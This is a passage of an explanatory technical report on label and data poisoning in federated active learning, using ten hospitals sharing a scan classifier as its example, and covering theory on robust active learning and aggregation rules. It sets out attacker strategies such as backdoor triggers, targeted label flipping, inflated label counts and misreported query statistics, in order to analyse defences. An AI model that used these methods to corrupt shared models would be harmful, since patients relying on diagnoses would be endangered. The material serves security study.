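# Security of federated active learning against label and data poisoning

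## How federated active learning works and where it can be poisoned

Federated active learning trains one machine learning model across several organisations or devices that keep their data to themselves and can label only a little of it. It combines two older techniques. Federated learning lets hospitals, companies or phones train a shared model by exchanging model parameters instead of records. Active learning reduces labelling by using software to rank the unlabelled examples, so that a person labels only those likely to improve the model most. Hospitals have both problems, since privacy rules keep scans inside each hospital and a radiologist has to look at each scan to label it.

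A *site* is a participant that holds data. The *orchestrator* is the software, and the party running it, that sends out the model, combines what the sites return and decides when to query and retrain. It never holds the raw data, which protects patients but also means that nobody at the centre can open a suspicious scan or check a label. *Poisoning* is deliberate interference with the data, labels or parameters from which a model learns. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that federated learning is more exposed to poisoning than centralised training because the centre cannot see the sites' data.

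### Federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the technique at Google, as a way to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in communication rounds. The orchestrator sends the current *global model*, in effect a long list of numbers called parameters, to some or all of the sites. Each site trains it further on its own labelled examples and sends back the result, its *local model*. The orchestrator then averages the local models, parameter by parameter:

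w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the local model from site k, nₖ is the number of training examples at that site, and n is the total over all sites. Suppose one hospital has 300 labelled scans and returns 2.0 for some parameter, while another has 100 and returns 6.0. The new global value is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 6.0 = 3.0.

If every site takes one gradient step (a small adjustment that reduces the error on its own data), this average equals the step a central computer would take on the pooled data. Federated averaging reduces communication by letting sites take many steps between averages, so the two are no longer exactly equal. McMahan and colleagues found that the method worked well anyway. They also listed sites that send corrupted updates among the practical problems they did not address.

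*Data heterogeneity* means that sites differ in the kinds and proportions of data they hold. For example, a cancer centre sees far more malignant scans than a rural clinic. Papers call such data non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". Experimenters usually create it by dividing a public dataset among simulated sites with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α sets how uneven the division is. *Federated Active Learning Under Extreme Non-IID and Global Class Imbalance* (Zong and Huang, 2026) uses α = 0.1 for sites that differ strongly and α = 100 for sites that are nearly alike. Heterogeneity is a security problem because an honest hospital with unusual patients sends an unusual update, and an attacker may do the same.

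An update can also reveal the data it was computed from. McMahan and colleagues note that with a simple model that records which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. *Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic method that lets the orchestrator see only the sum of the sites' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a protocol in which each pair of sites shares a random mask that cancels in the sum. For example, two hospitals might hold the values 3 and 5 and share a mask of 40, using arithmetic that wraps round at 100. The first adds the mask and sends 43, and the second subtracts it and sends 65. The sum is 108, which wraps to the correct total of 8, but neither number alone reveals anything about the hospital's value. For a weighted average, each site multiplies its parameters by nₖ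 before masking them.

If a site drops out halfway, the remaining masks no longer cancel, so the protocol also has sites exchange encrypted shares of their secrets, which let the others agree on who remains. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) requires that the orchestrator recover the sum of the surviving sites' updates, and that each update stay private even if the orchestrator colludes with up to T of those sites. The masks protect malicious and honest updates equally well.

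McMahan and colleagues could mostly take labels for granted on phones, because the next word someone types is itself the label, but someone has to label scans.

### Active learning

Labelling data can take far longer than collecting it. In speech recognition, for example, marking the individual sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). An active learning system therefore starts with a small labelled set and an *unlabelled pool*, from which it chooses examples to have labelled next.

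The basic loop is old. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set it out in four steps:

1. Apply the current model to each unlabelled example.
2. Find the b examples whose class is least certain.
3. Have a teacher label them.
4. Train a new model on everything labelled so far, and start again.

The experiment used 319,463 newswire headlines. Each run started with 3 labelled examples and added 249 batches of 4, for a total of 999 labels. The method reduced the number of labels needed to reach a given level of effectiveness by up to 500-fold. Each category covered fewer than one headline in 200, so a random sample would waste most of its labels on headlines outside the category.

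The *annotator* is the person or model that supplies the labels. Papers often say "oracle", an unfortunate word when discussing poisoning because it suggests the labels are correct, and the loop doesn't check them. As Settles describes the loop, the newly labelled example joins the labelled set and ordinary training continues.

The *acquisition function* is the rule that scores the pool and picks the queries. Three common ones use only the model's class probabilities, the highest of which is written p₁ and the second highest p₂. For example, a model that sorts scans into healthy, benign and malignant might assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 to scan A in the pool, and 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 to scan B.

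Least confidence looks only at the top class and queries the scan with the highest value of

LC = 1 − p₁

Scan A scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and scan B scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so B goes to the annotator.

Margin compares the top two classes and queries the scan with the lowest value of

M = p₁ − p₂

Scan A scores 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02 and scan B scores 0.45 − 0.28 = 0.17. Now A goes to the annotator.

Entropy takes in the whole distribution and queries the scan with the highest value of

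H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For scan A the three terms are 0.500 + 0.508 + 0.113 = 1.12 bits. For scan B they are 0.518 + 0.514 + 0.510 = 1.54 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes, so the choice is B again. With only two classes, all three rules always pick the example whose probability is nearest 0.5.

Other acquisition functions select for variety by comparing the model's internal representations of the examples and choosing a set that covers the pool well. In every case the score depends on both the example and the current model, so anyone who can alter either can influence which examples get labelled.

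### One round at ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals train a shared model to read scans. Each has 10,000 unlabelled scans and can pay for 100 labels per round, so together they label 1,000 of their 100,000 scans each round. There is no useful model in the first round, so under the standard procedure in *FAST* (2025), each site picks its first scans at random. In later rounds, the global model selects the scans to label.

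A later round begins with the orchestrator sending the global model to all ten hospitals. Every hospital then knows all the model's parameters, as the orchestrator does, and so does an intruder in any hospital. The intruder can run the acquisition function in private to see how a given scan would score. The orchestrator does not know what else a hospital does with its copy. In *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore assume that an attacker in federated learning can generally inspect the model from at least some rounds.

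Each hospital then runs the model on its pool of scans and sends the 100 highest-ranked scans to its annotators. The scans, scores and ranking stay inside the hospital, so the orchestrator has little information beyond the number of queries it allowed.

In some designs, the orchestrator helps choose which examples to label, because hospitals with similar patients would otherwise use their label budgets on similar scans. In *Coordination on a Budget*, by Mohr and Weinshall (2026), each site sends embeddings, which are short numerical summaries of its examples, and the orchestrator uses them to pick queries under a separate label budget for each site. Embeddings can leak information about the underlying images, so the paper also describes a version that exchanges only summary figures. Each site proposes the centre of a region it has not yet covered. Every site then reports how many of its own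 uncovered examples fall in each proposed region, and the orchestrator chooses the region with the largest total. The sites report their distance from its centre, and the closest eligible example is labelled. The orchestrator still sees none of the examples, so it cannot check the reported centres, counts and distances against them.

The radiologists then label their 100 scans, and the labels stay local too. The orchestrator may receive a count of the labels, but it does not receive the labels themselves and has no information about who gave them or whether two radiologists disagreed about a scan.

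After that, each hospital trains the model on all the scans it has labelled so far. The orchestrator can prescribe the training program and the number of passes, but under the ordinary protocol it cannot confirm that a hospital complied.

Finally, the hospitals send their updates. Without secure aggregation, the orchestrator can inspect ten local models and ten declared label counts. It can compare the updates with one another or combine them using robust aggregation, a family of methods meant to limit the effect of a few bad updates. If it has a *reference set*, a small trusted labelled dataset, it can also test each local model separately. With secure aggregation, it can inspect only the sum of the updates and test only the combined model.

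Training usually takes several of these exchanges before the next round of queries. Zong and Huang define federated active learning as having a complete federated training run in each query round. An attacker who tampers with updates therefore gets many chances to poison the model for each chance a malicious annotator gets.

The new global model then ranks the scans left in each pool, so a corrupted update from one hospital can change which scans the radiologists at the other nine label next. Ordinary federated learning does not have this risk. Some systems rank with a local model instead. This removes the risk if the local model has learned only from local data, but not if it started the round as a copy of the global model.

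### Entry points and who can reach them

| Entry point | What the attacker changes | Who can reach it | What the orchestrator sees of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pool | The scans, before labelling | Outside data supplier, compromised site | Nothing directly |
| Annotator | The labels of queried scans | Bribed or careless annotator, compromised site | Nothing directly |
| Self-reported numbers | Uncertainty scores, coverage counts, label counts | Compromised site, colluding sites | The numbers, without evidence |
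| Local training | Data, labels, training settings | Compromised site, colluding sites | Only the resulting update |
| The update itself | The parameters, after training | Compromised site, colluding sites | Each update, or only the sum |

An outside supplier, such as an imaging contractor or the publisher of a dataset that a hospital downloads, has the least access. It can put scans into the pool but cannot make anyone label them. Its success depends first on the *poison selection rate*, the share of the poisoned examples that the acquisition function picks. Suppose a supplier plants 100 altered scans among one hospital's 10,000. A random draw of 100 would include one altered scan on average, a selection rate of 1%. If the supplier could make the model less certain about all 100 altered scans than about any genuine scan, the rate would be 100%, and the altered scans would use up the hospital's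 labeling budget for the round.

The supplier does not choose the labels either, so it is in the position of a *clean-label poisoning* attacker, who alters the example itself so that it does harm even when its label is correct. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) considers this a realistic threat wherever labelling happens outside the attacker's reach. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform and antivirus signatures supply the label. A pool of unlabelled scans is similar. The alteration could also mislead an honest radiologist into giving a wrong label.

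An annotator, by contrast, controls labels but not images, and sees only the scans that the acquisition function picks. *Label flipping* means deliberately giving training examples wrong labels. A radiologist who flips 10 of the 100 labels at one hospital corrupts 10% of that hospital's new labels and 1% of the federation's. If all ten hospitals buy their labels from the same firm, or use the same model as annotator, the same rate of flipping corrupts 10% of the new labels across the federation. Careless annotators also make mistakes, but these tend to be scattered, while a bribed annotator can place every error where it does the most damage. Deliberate errors are probably harder to tell from careless ones here than in ordinary labelling, because the acquisition function picks the scans on which the model's probabilities are most evenly split, and many of those will also be hard for an honest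 expert.

A site can gain influence by overstating how many labels it has, because that count sets its weight in the average. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) points out that each site declares its own count without verification. In the ten-hospital example, a hospital that declared 1,000 labels against 100 at each of the others would get 1,000/1,900 of the weight, about 53%. An orchestrator that had itself set the budget at 100 would detect this, but not a hospital that labelled 20 scans and declared 100. Shi and colleagues consider the smaller overstatement more practical, since all the declared sizes then look alike.

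A dishonest site can also misreport the numbers that steer the queries. In the summary-figure version of Mohr and Weinshall, once somebody has labelled an example in the chosen region, every site marks its own examples there as covered. Nothing in the procedure checks the counts or distances, so a dishonest hospital could propose the region where a rare tumour lies, report an enormous count for it, and then report a distance of zero. The query would go to that hospital, and the other nine would treat their own scans of the tumour as already covered. Zong and Huang's method needs only one figure from each site, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how balanced the classes are. The orchestrator averages these figures in the first round and sends every site the average, which then stays fixed. Each site combines the average with its own estimate of how far its data differ from the federation's,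 which it does not upload, to decide whether the global or the local model should choose its queries. If nine hospitals reported 0.2 and the tenth reported 1, the average would be 0.28 instead of 0.2 for the rest of the project.

An attacker who controls a compromised site can do everything a supplier or an annotator can do there, and also controls training and the update. The attacker may be the hospital's management, an employee or an outside intruder, and these look the same from the centre. Researchers often call such a participant Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) uses a typically severe threat model, in which a malicious site may submit any gradient and any reported loss, and the attackers know the whole system and can work together. This model allows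 for an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

Collusion between sites matters because many checks compare each site's update with the others. One unusual update among ten stands out, but if four hospitals send similar updates, the orchestrator must determine whether they are colluding or have similar patients. Li and colleagues treat the degree of collusion as the main measure of an attacker's capacity in federated learning.

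A poisoner could be the orchestrator or someone on the network between it and the sites. Liang and colleagues consider both possibilities but regard the sites as the most common source of poisoning. The discussion below assumes an honest orchestrator because it covers how the orchestrator can defend against the other attackers.

### What the attacker wants, and by which means

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the global model perform badly on everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and observes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. But an orchestrator without a reference set may have to get those measures from the hospitals, including the dishonest one.

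An attacker may instead want errors on one class, such as malignant scans classified as benign. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this, because if 2% of test scans are malignant and the model misses all of them, it falls by at most two percentage points. NIST uses "targeted poisoning" only for attacks that change predictions on a small number of chosen inputs, while Liang and colleagues use "targeted" for any attack that damages one subtask and spares the rest, including attacks on whole classes.

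A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain trigger. In the original form, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to the desired class. At the hospitals, the trigger might be a faint mark in the corner of a scan, and the chosen answer "healthy". The model can perform normally on scans without the mark, so a test on clean data may not reveal the backdoor. NIST notes that the attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the scans that will carry the trigger. The usual measure for backdoors and targeted errors is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Liang and colleagues call backdoor attacks in general "clean label" because, they say, these attacks leave labels unchanged. This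 report follows NIST's usage, in which a backdoor may or may not come with false labels.

An attacker can pursue any of these aims by either of two methods. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts examples or labels and lets training run as usual. In direct tampering, which NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters. Shi and colleagues give the simple variants of direct tampering, which are reversing the sign of an honest update, enlarging it, or replacing it with random numbers.

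Data poisoning is more constrained than editing the update directly, because the training program must be able to produce the update from some set of scans and labels. Someone who edits the update can send any values. If ten hospitals have equal weight, one that wants to move a global parameter by 1 has to move its own by 10, and an attacker with access to the update can multiply the change to reach that size. Suppliers and annotators can only poison data, because direct editing is limited to a site or someone who has broken into its connection.

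This division also affects how well existing evidence applies to federated active learning. Shi and colleagues observed in 2021 that nearly all defences against malicious sites assumed fully labelled data, and argued that scarce labels would make honest updates differ more from each other and so make malicious ones harder to detect. They were considering sites that use the model's own guesses as labels for unlabelled data, which federated active learning does not require. But its training data is skewed in another way, because each hospital trains on a few hundred scans that an acquisition function picked for being unusual or hard. Even two hospitals with identical patients may therefore end up with rather different training sets.

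## What has been proved about learning from corrupted labels

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, even untried ones, but those assumptions must be simple enough to reason about. Theorists have therefore mostly studied the two halves of federated active learning separately. Some results concern a single learner that chooses which labels to request and receives some wrong ones. Others concern an orchestrator that combines updates from several sites, some of them malicious, while each site's labelled data stay fixed.

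### Requesting labels when some answers are false

*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies a single learner that sorts examples into two classes. The examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request each label. It starts with a finite list of candidate classifiers ("hypotheses") and tries to find the one with the lowest error on honest labels, written R*. R* is above zero whenever no candidate is perfect.

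Before the first example arrives, an adversary decides how to falsify the labels at every step. If η*(x) is the honest probability that example x belongs to class 1, and ηₜ(x) is the falsified probability at step t, the corruption at that step is

cₜ = maxₓ |η*(x) − ηₜ(x)|

and C is the sum over all n steps. An adversary who dictates the labels at 100 steps and leaves the others alone has a C of at most 100, whether or not the learner requests those labels. The learner knows neither C nor when the corruption happens.

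RobustCAL, the established algorithm for active learning without an adversary, saves labels by eliminating candidate classifiers. It requests a label only if the remaining candidates disagree about the example, and from time to time it deletes those that have made clearly more mistakes than the best one. When no adversary corrupts the labels, hardly any method can do better.

Suppose each scan is reduced to one measurement between 0 and 100, tumours are malignant above 50, and the learner must choose a cut-off from 10, 20, 30 and so on. A corrupt annotator answers the first queries and labels every scan between 50 and 60 benign. After enough of these answers, the learner deletes the cut-off 50 and all lower ones. Every remaining cut-off classifies a scan at 55 as benign, so the learner never queries such a scan again. Even if the annotator is honest from then on, the learner will miss every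 malignant tumour between 50 and 60. A learner that queried every scan would keep receiving correct labels for this range, and they would eventually outnumber the false ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that RobustCAL with a more lenient deletion rule works almost as well as it does without corruption if, at every check, the total corruption is at most one eighth of the number of steps so far. An adversary who corrupts all the labels at the start breaks this condition even when C is tiny.

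The repaired algorithm, CALruption, never deletes a candidate. It divides the stream into epochs, each four times as long as the last, and at the end of each epoch estimates how much worse each candidate is than the best one. It uses these estimates to set the probability of requesting a label, which is high where apparently good candidates disagree, and low but above zero where only apparently poor ones disagree with the rest. To correct for the uneven sampling, it divides each observed mistake by the probability with which it requested that label, so a mistake on a label requested with probability 1/50 counts as 50. These rare, large values make a simple average erratic, so the algorithm uses an estimator designed for them. In the cut-off example, the learner would still occasionally ask about a scan at 55. Because later epochs are much longer, the early false labels would matter less and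 less, until 50 again looked like the best cut-off.

With high probability, the final classifier's error exceeds R* by at most

ε + 24C/n

where ε is a target accuracy that the user picks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of labels is about

θ × ((R*)²n + C)

Here θ is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how much of the data the candidates still disagree about as they get closer to the best one. If θ is a modest constant, each unit of corruption requires roughly a constant number of extra labels, and with no corruption the number of labels needed matches RobustCAL's.

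The error bound depends heavily on when the corruption occurs. In any epoch where at most 1/32 of the steps are corrupted, the theorem multiplies the corruption's contribution by R*. Suppose the best candidate errs on 5% of scans (R* = 0.05) and 1% of all steps are corrupted. If the corruption is spread evenly, it adds at most 24 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1.2 percentage points of error. If it is concentrated in a few short epochs, the bound on the added error can rise to 24 × 0.01, or 24 points. For a learner that labels everything, the corresponding term is 8 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.4 points, regardless of timing. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could close this gap.

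With the constants in the proof, the guarantee also requires a stream of more than 70 million unlabelled examples for a target accuracy of 0.1, while the ten hospitals in the earlier example have 100,000 scans between them. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary in practice, so the growth rates are more informative than the absolute numbers. CALruption also has to compare every pair of candidates, so it can't be used on a neural network without changes.

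The weakness that CALruption repairs probably affects neural networks too. A neural network keeps no list of candidates, but least confidence, margin and entropy all rank a scan low once the model is confident about it. If false labels have made the model confidently wrong about some kind of tumour, the acquisition function will stop sending scans of that tumour to the annotator. In a federation, the same global model may rank the scans at every hospital, so false labels at one hospital could stop these queries at all of them. CALruption suggests a remedy: keep labelling a few scans about which the model is already confident.

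### What a guarantee for one prediction means

The adversary in that work plans everything in advance and falsifies only labels. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) allows a much stronger adversary, who knows which test scan the hospital will later ask about and can change any share η of the training examples, including their labels. But most of its theorems assume that one of the candidates classifies all honest data correctly, so that R* is zero.

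For each test scan, their learner returns a label and a robustness level η. The label is correct unless the true classifier is missing from the learner's list of candidates or the adversary has corrupted more than a share η of the training data. Earlier certificates against poisoning guaranteed only that the adversary could not have changed the prediction, which is true even of a program that labels every scan healthy regardless of its training data.

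To find the robustness level, the learner considers each possible label for the test scan and finds the candidate that assigns that label with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training scans. The best candidate that labels the test scan malignant makes 10 mistakes, and the best one that labels it healthy makes 60. If the test scan were healthy, the true classifier would make at least 60 mistakes on the training data. It makes none on honest data, so the adversary would have had to corrupt at least 60 training scans. The learner therefore answers "malignant" with a robustness level of 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%. If the two candidates made equally many mistakes, it would abstain.

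Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner with this kind of guarantee can cover more test points. How many it covers depends on the problem. For flat decision boundaries in d dimensions, with the data spread uniformly over a ball, the share of test points with a robustness level of at least η is at least

1 − π√d (2η + ε)

where ε shrinks as the dataset grows. In nine dimensions, with 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 0.001, that is 80%. With 5% poisoned it falls to about 5%, and in 100 dimensions it is 34% even with 1% poisoned.

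They suggest that such estimates could help someone decide whether a federated model is safe to deploy when an adversary controls the machines that hold a share η of the data. If one of ten hospitals is compromised and all ten hold equal amounts of data, η = 0.1. The formula is then negative in nine dimensions, so it gives no guarantee.

Corrupted labels can do more harm in active learning, because the adversary can use all its corruptions on the examples whose labels the learner will request. In the strictest version, the adversary can predict every query, so with a pool of m examples it can make the first ηm labels the learner receives all false. The algorithm goes through the pool in order and requests a label only where the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. It discards a candidate only after that candidate has made more than ηm mistakes, so it never discards the true classifier.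 However, the user has to know η in advance, whereas CALruption does not need C as an input.

The algorithm needs about θ(ηm + d) labels, again ignoring constants and logarithms, where d measures how flexible the candidates are. In the nine-dimensional example, θ is at most 9.4. For a hospital with a pool of 10,000 scans, the term θηm is about 940 labels if 1% of the pool is corrupt. If 10% is corrupt, it is about 9,400, so the hospital might as well label every scan.

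The number of labels needed no longer depends on the size of the pool if the learner picks its queries at random and the adversary cannot see the random numbers. It still grows with ((η + ε)/ε)², which is 1 for clean data, 4 when η equals ε and 121 when η is ten times ε. Secret randomness could hinder an outside supplier of scans, but not a compromised hospital, which runs its own acquisition function and sees every query.

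### Checking a cheap annotator against a trusted one

In the results so far, the learner had no annotator it could rely on. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives it two annotators. In the paper's example, one is a physician, whose labels are expensive and treated as correct, and the other is a medical resident, whose labels are cheap and may be wrong for any kind of image. The aim is to match the physician's labels while requesting as few of them as possible.

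The algorithm trains a second model, the difference classifier, to predict which images the physician and the resident will label differently. It sends those images to the physician and the rest to the resident. An ordinary classifier would not be good enough because whenever it wrongly predicted agreement, a false label would enter the training data. If these errors followed a pattern, more data would not remove the bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore cap the rate of missed disagreements and, within that cap, minimise the number of images sent to the physician.

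Training the difference classifier requires images that both people have labelled, and these are expensive to obtain. The algorithm reduces the number needed by taking them only from the region where the surviving candidates still disagree, since it requests no labels elsewhere. It trains a new difference classifier in every epoch, as that region shrinks and the target error halves.

The final classifier's error on the physician's labels is within ε of the best candidate's if some difference classifier misses few enough disagreements. This condition is easy to meet, because a rule that sends every image to the physician misses none. But in the worst case, the physician has to label about as many images as without the resident, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The physician labels fewer images when the resident is right about much of the region near the decision boundary and the difference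 classifier can learn where. In a favourable case with flat boundaries in d dimensions, the main term in the number of physician labels falls by a factor of √d, or 10 when d = 100.

A malicious resident could get around this, because the theorem assumes that the chance of a false label depends only on the image. A resident who could tell which images the physician would also label could label those correctly and lie about the others, so the hospital would have to hide which images are double-checked. The checking also requires a trusted annotator who can see the scans, so the orchestrator cannot do it and each hospital would need its own annotator. At a compromised hospital, the attacker might choose that person.

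### Rules for combining updates

False labels affect the orchestrator only through the updates. The worst-case attacker is a Byzantine site, which can send any numbers. To defend against such a site, robust aggregation replaces the mean with rules whose results a few extreme values cannot change much.

Suppose four honest hospitals return 1, 1, 1 and 5 for some parameter, perhaps because the fourth has unusual patients. Their equally weighted mean, 2, is the value the orchestrator should recover. A fifth hospital either has trained honestly on false labels and returns −1, or belongs to an attacker and returns −100. In the table, K is the number of sites (here 5) and M is the number of malicious sites the orchestrator allows for (here 1).

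| Rule | Result it returns | Fifth update −1 | Fifth update −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of all updates | 1.4 | −18.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | The median of each parameter separately | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | The average of each parameter after dropping the M highest and M lowest values | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all updates | 1 | 1 |
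| Krum | The one update with the smallest total squared distance to its K − M − 2 nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 |

When the attacker sends −100, the four robust rules ignore it, while the mean is off by 20.4. With the label-poisoned update, the robust rules do worse than the mean (off by 1 rather than 0.6) because they also ignore the honest hospital that sent 5.

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are the same when there is only one parameter, but with more they can differ widely. If three honest hospitals send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which discards what all three have learned. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. Krum always returns a single hospital's update, so it discards what the others learned in that round.

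The usual measure of robustness compares a rule's error with the spread of the honest updates. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, state it as follows. A rule F is (M, κ)-robust if, for every group B of K − M sites,

‖F(w₁, …, w_K) − w̄_B‖² ≤ κ × (1/(K − M)) Σ_{k∈B} ‖w_k − w̄_B‖²

where w̄_B is the mean of the group. The inequality has to hold for every group because the orchestrator does not know which sites are honest. If all honest sites agree, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return exactly their common update. The more they differ, the larger the error that the definition allows. The plain mean fails for any κ, since one malicious site can make the left-hand side as large as it likes.

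Karakulev and colleagues start from a rule that finds the K − M updates lying closest together and averages them. They prove that it is robust with κ = 4(1 + M/(K − 2M)), which is 16/3 for five hospitals and one attacker. The honest updates 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average squared distance of 3 from their mean, so the squared error is guaranteed to be at most 16. In the example, the rule would keep the attacker's −1, drop the honest 5 and return 0.5, for a squared error of 2.25, which is well within the guarantee. Checking every group is too slow with many sites, so their practical method estimates the probability that each site is honest.

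### When the plain mean does better

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that the mean's advantage in the −1 column extends beyond small examples. In their setting, any share of a poisoned site's labels may be false, but the site otherwise runs the prescribed program correctly, as a hospital with a bribed annotator would.

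The theorems depend on two bounds, ξ and A, which hold throughout training. Each honest site's gradient lies within ξ of the honest average, so ξ measures data heterogeneity. Each poisoned site's gradient lies within A of the same average. The theorems also make the standard assumptions that the loss is smooth and bounded below and that random sampling adds only limited noise to each site's gradient.

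Peng and colleagues prove that the limit A exists for false labels in softmax regression, a simple classifier, whereas a Byzantine site can exceed any such limit immediately. The label determines which class the gradient pushes up, but the size of the push depends on the image, which an annotator cannot change. They also show that A is at most of the same order as ξ if each honest site holds a single class that no other honest site has, and if the images at all sites have similar overall pixel values.

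Let δ be the share of poisoned sites. The mean of all updates equals the honest mean plus δ times the difference between the poisoned and honest means, so its error is at most δA. In the five-hospital example, δ is 1/5 and A is 3, which gives the error of 0.6.

For robust rules, they use a variant of the measure above, in which the error is at most ρ times ξ, the largest distance of an honest update from the honest mean. They prove that no rule can guarantee a ρ below the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. For one poisoned hospital in five, this limit is 1/3. In the example ξ is 3, so the error can be as large as 1, which is the median's error. The mean stays closer than the median to the honest mean of 2 until the poisoned update falls to −3.

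Peng and colleagues then analyze how these errors affect training. They measure the result by the squared gradient of the honest sites' average loss, which would be zero if training had reached a stationary point of that loss. The part that remains no matter how long training lasts is of order ρ²ξ² for a robust rule and δ²A² for the mean.

The table below gives these orders, without constant factors, when A is of the same order as ξ. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the current average. Centred clipping shortens any update that is too far from a reference point, then averages the updates.

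| Rule | Remaining error | One site in ten poisoned | Three in ten poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 0.56ξ² |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020ξ² | 9ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1ξ² | 0.3ξ² |
| Lower limit for any rule | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.09ξ² |

The proof of the lower limit uses two situations that the orchestrator cannot tell apart. In both, the data at nine hospitals move the model in one direction and the data at the tenth move it in another. In the first situation, the tenth hospital's data are poisoned, and the orchestrator should follow the other nine. In the second, the tenth hospital is honest but has unusual patients, and one of the nine has false labels that make it resemble the rest. The ten updates are identical in both situations, so any rule applied without knowing which hospitals are honest must give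 the same answer. The honest gradients in the two situations differ by δ times the smaller of A and ξ, so in at least one of them the error is at least half that amount.

The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its theorems. The lower bound shows that no rule can beat the mean by more than a constant factor in this setting. But the table gives only upper bounds for the robust rules, and when few sites are poisoned, the bounds for trimmed mean and FABA have the same order as the bound for the mean. The table also omits a factor in the proof for trimmed mean that grows with the number of honest sites.

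The experimental results are more mixed. Peng and colleagues simulated ten sites, one of them poisoned, using standard datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs. When they gave each site a single class, the mean was the most accurate aggregation rule for every model they trained, but it was still much less accurate than it was without an attack. No rule could have recovered all of the lost accuracy, because the poisoned site held the only examples of its class.

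They also varied the heterogeneity gradually, using a small neural network on the digits. The poisoned site changed each digit b to 9 − b with some probability. The comparison included LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, which clusters the sites' gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. The figures below are test accuracies in per cent, and a lower α means the sites differ more.

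| α | Labels flipped at the poisoned site | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.1 | All | 83 | 81 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| 0.03 | All | 83 | 75 | 82 | 74 | 94 |
| 0.01 | All | 85 | 73 | 83 | 77 | 82 |
| 0.01 | None | 95 | 80 | 92 | 87 | 87 |

At α = 0.01 the mean does best, as the theory predicts. But trimmed mean trails the mean by 15 points even when no labels are flipped (last row), so most of its deficit comes from discarding honest sites. At α = 0.1 and 0.03, LFighter beats the mean by 11 points when the site flips every label. An orchestrator that chose the mean because its hospitals differ would therefore need to know that they differ enough for the mean to do better.

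Active learning may add to the differences between hospitals, which would favour the mean. The orchestrator can also compute the mean from the sum alone, and so keep secure aggregation. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla et al., 2022) approximates the geometric median through a few rounds of secure averaging, but the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and Krum usually need the individual updates. This case for the mean applies only to false labels. An attacker who controls the hospital, and not just its annotator, can send −100 as the fifth update, and the orchestrator cannot choose which of these attackers it will face.

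### Attacks on selection and aggregation together

None of the theorems above covers an attacker who targets both the queries and the updates over repeated rounds, and their assumptions prevent simply combining them. Peng and colleagues fix every site's labelled data before training starts, whereas in federated active learning the labelled data grow in each query round, and the global model may be used to choose the additions. Their sites also send an update after every gradient step, while federated averaging lets sites take many steps between updates. Chen and colleagues require the examples to arrive independently of the corruption, which no longer holds if a poisoned update influences which scans the annotators see. Balcan and colleagues allow the adversary to respond to queries, but they consider only a single learner that reads the labels directly.

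It is not clear whether active learning reduces the effect of poisoning or prolongs it. Suppose a poisoned update moves the global model's cut-off from 50 to 53 in the earlier example. The honest hospitals will next label scans near 53, where the model is now least certain, and their labels will tend to pull the cut-off back. If the update instead makes the model confident that some rare tumour is harmless, the honest hospitals may never label that tumour again, and the error will persist. A theorem about the full loop would have to establish how much poison is needed to cause such a persistent error.

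## Experiments on active learning at one site: poisoned examples that attract queries

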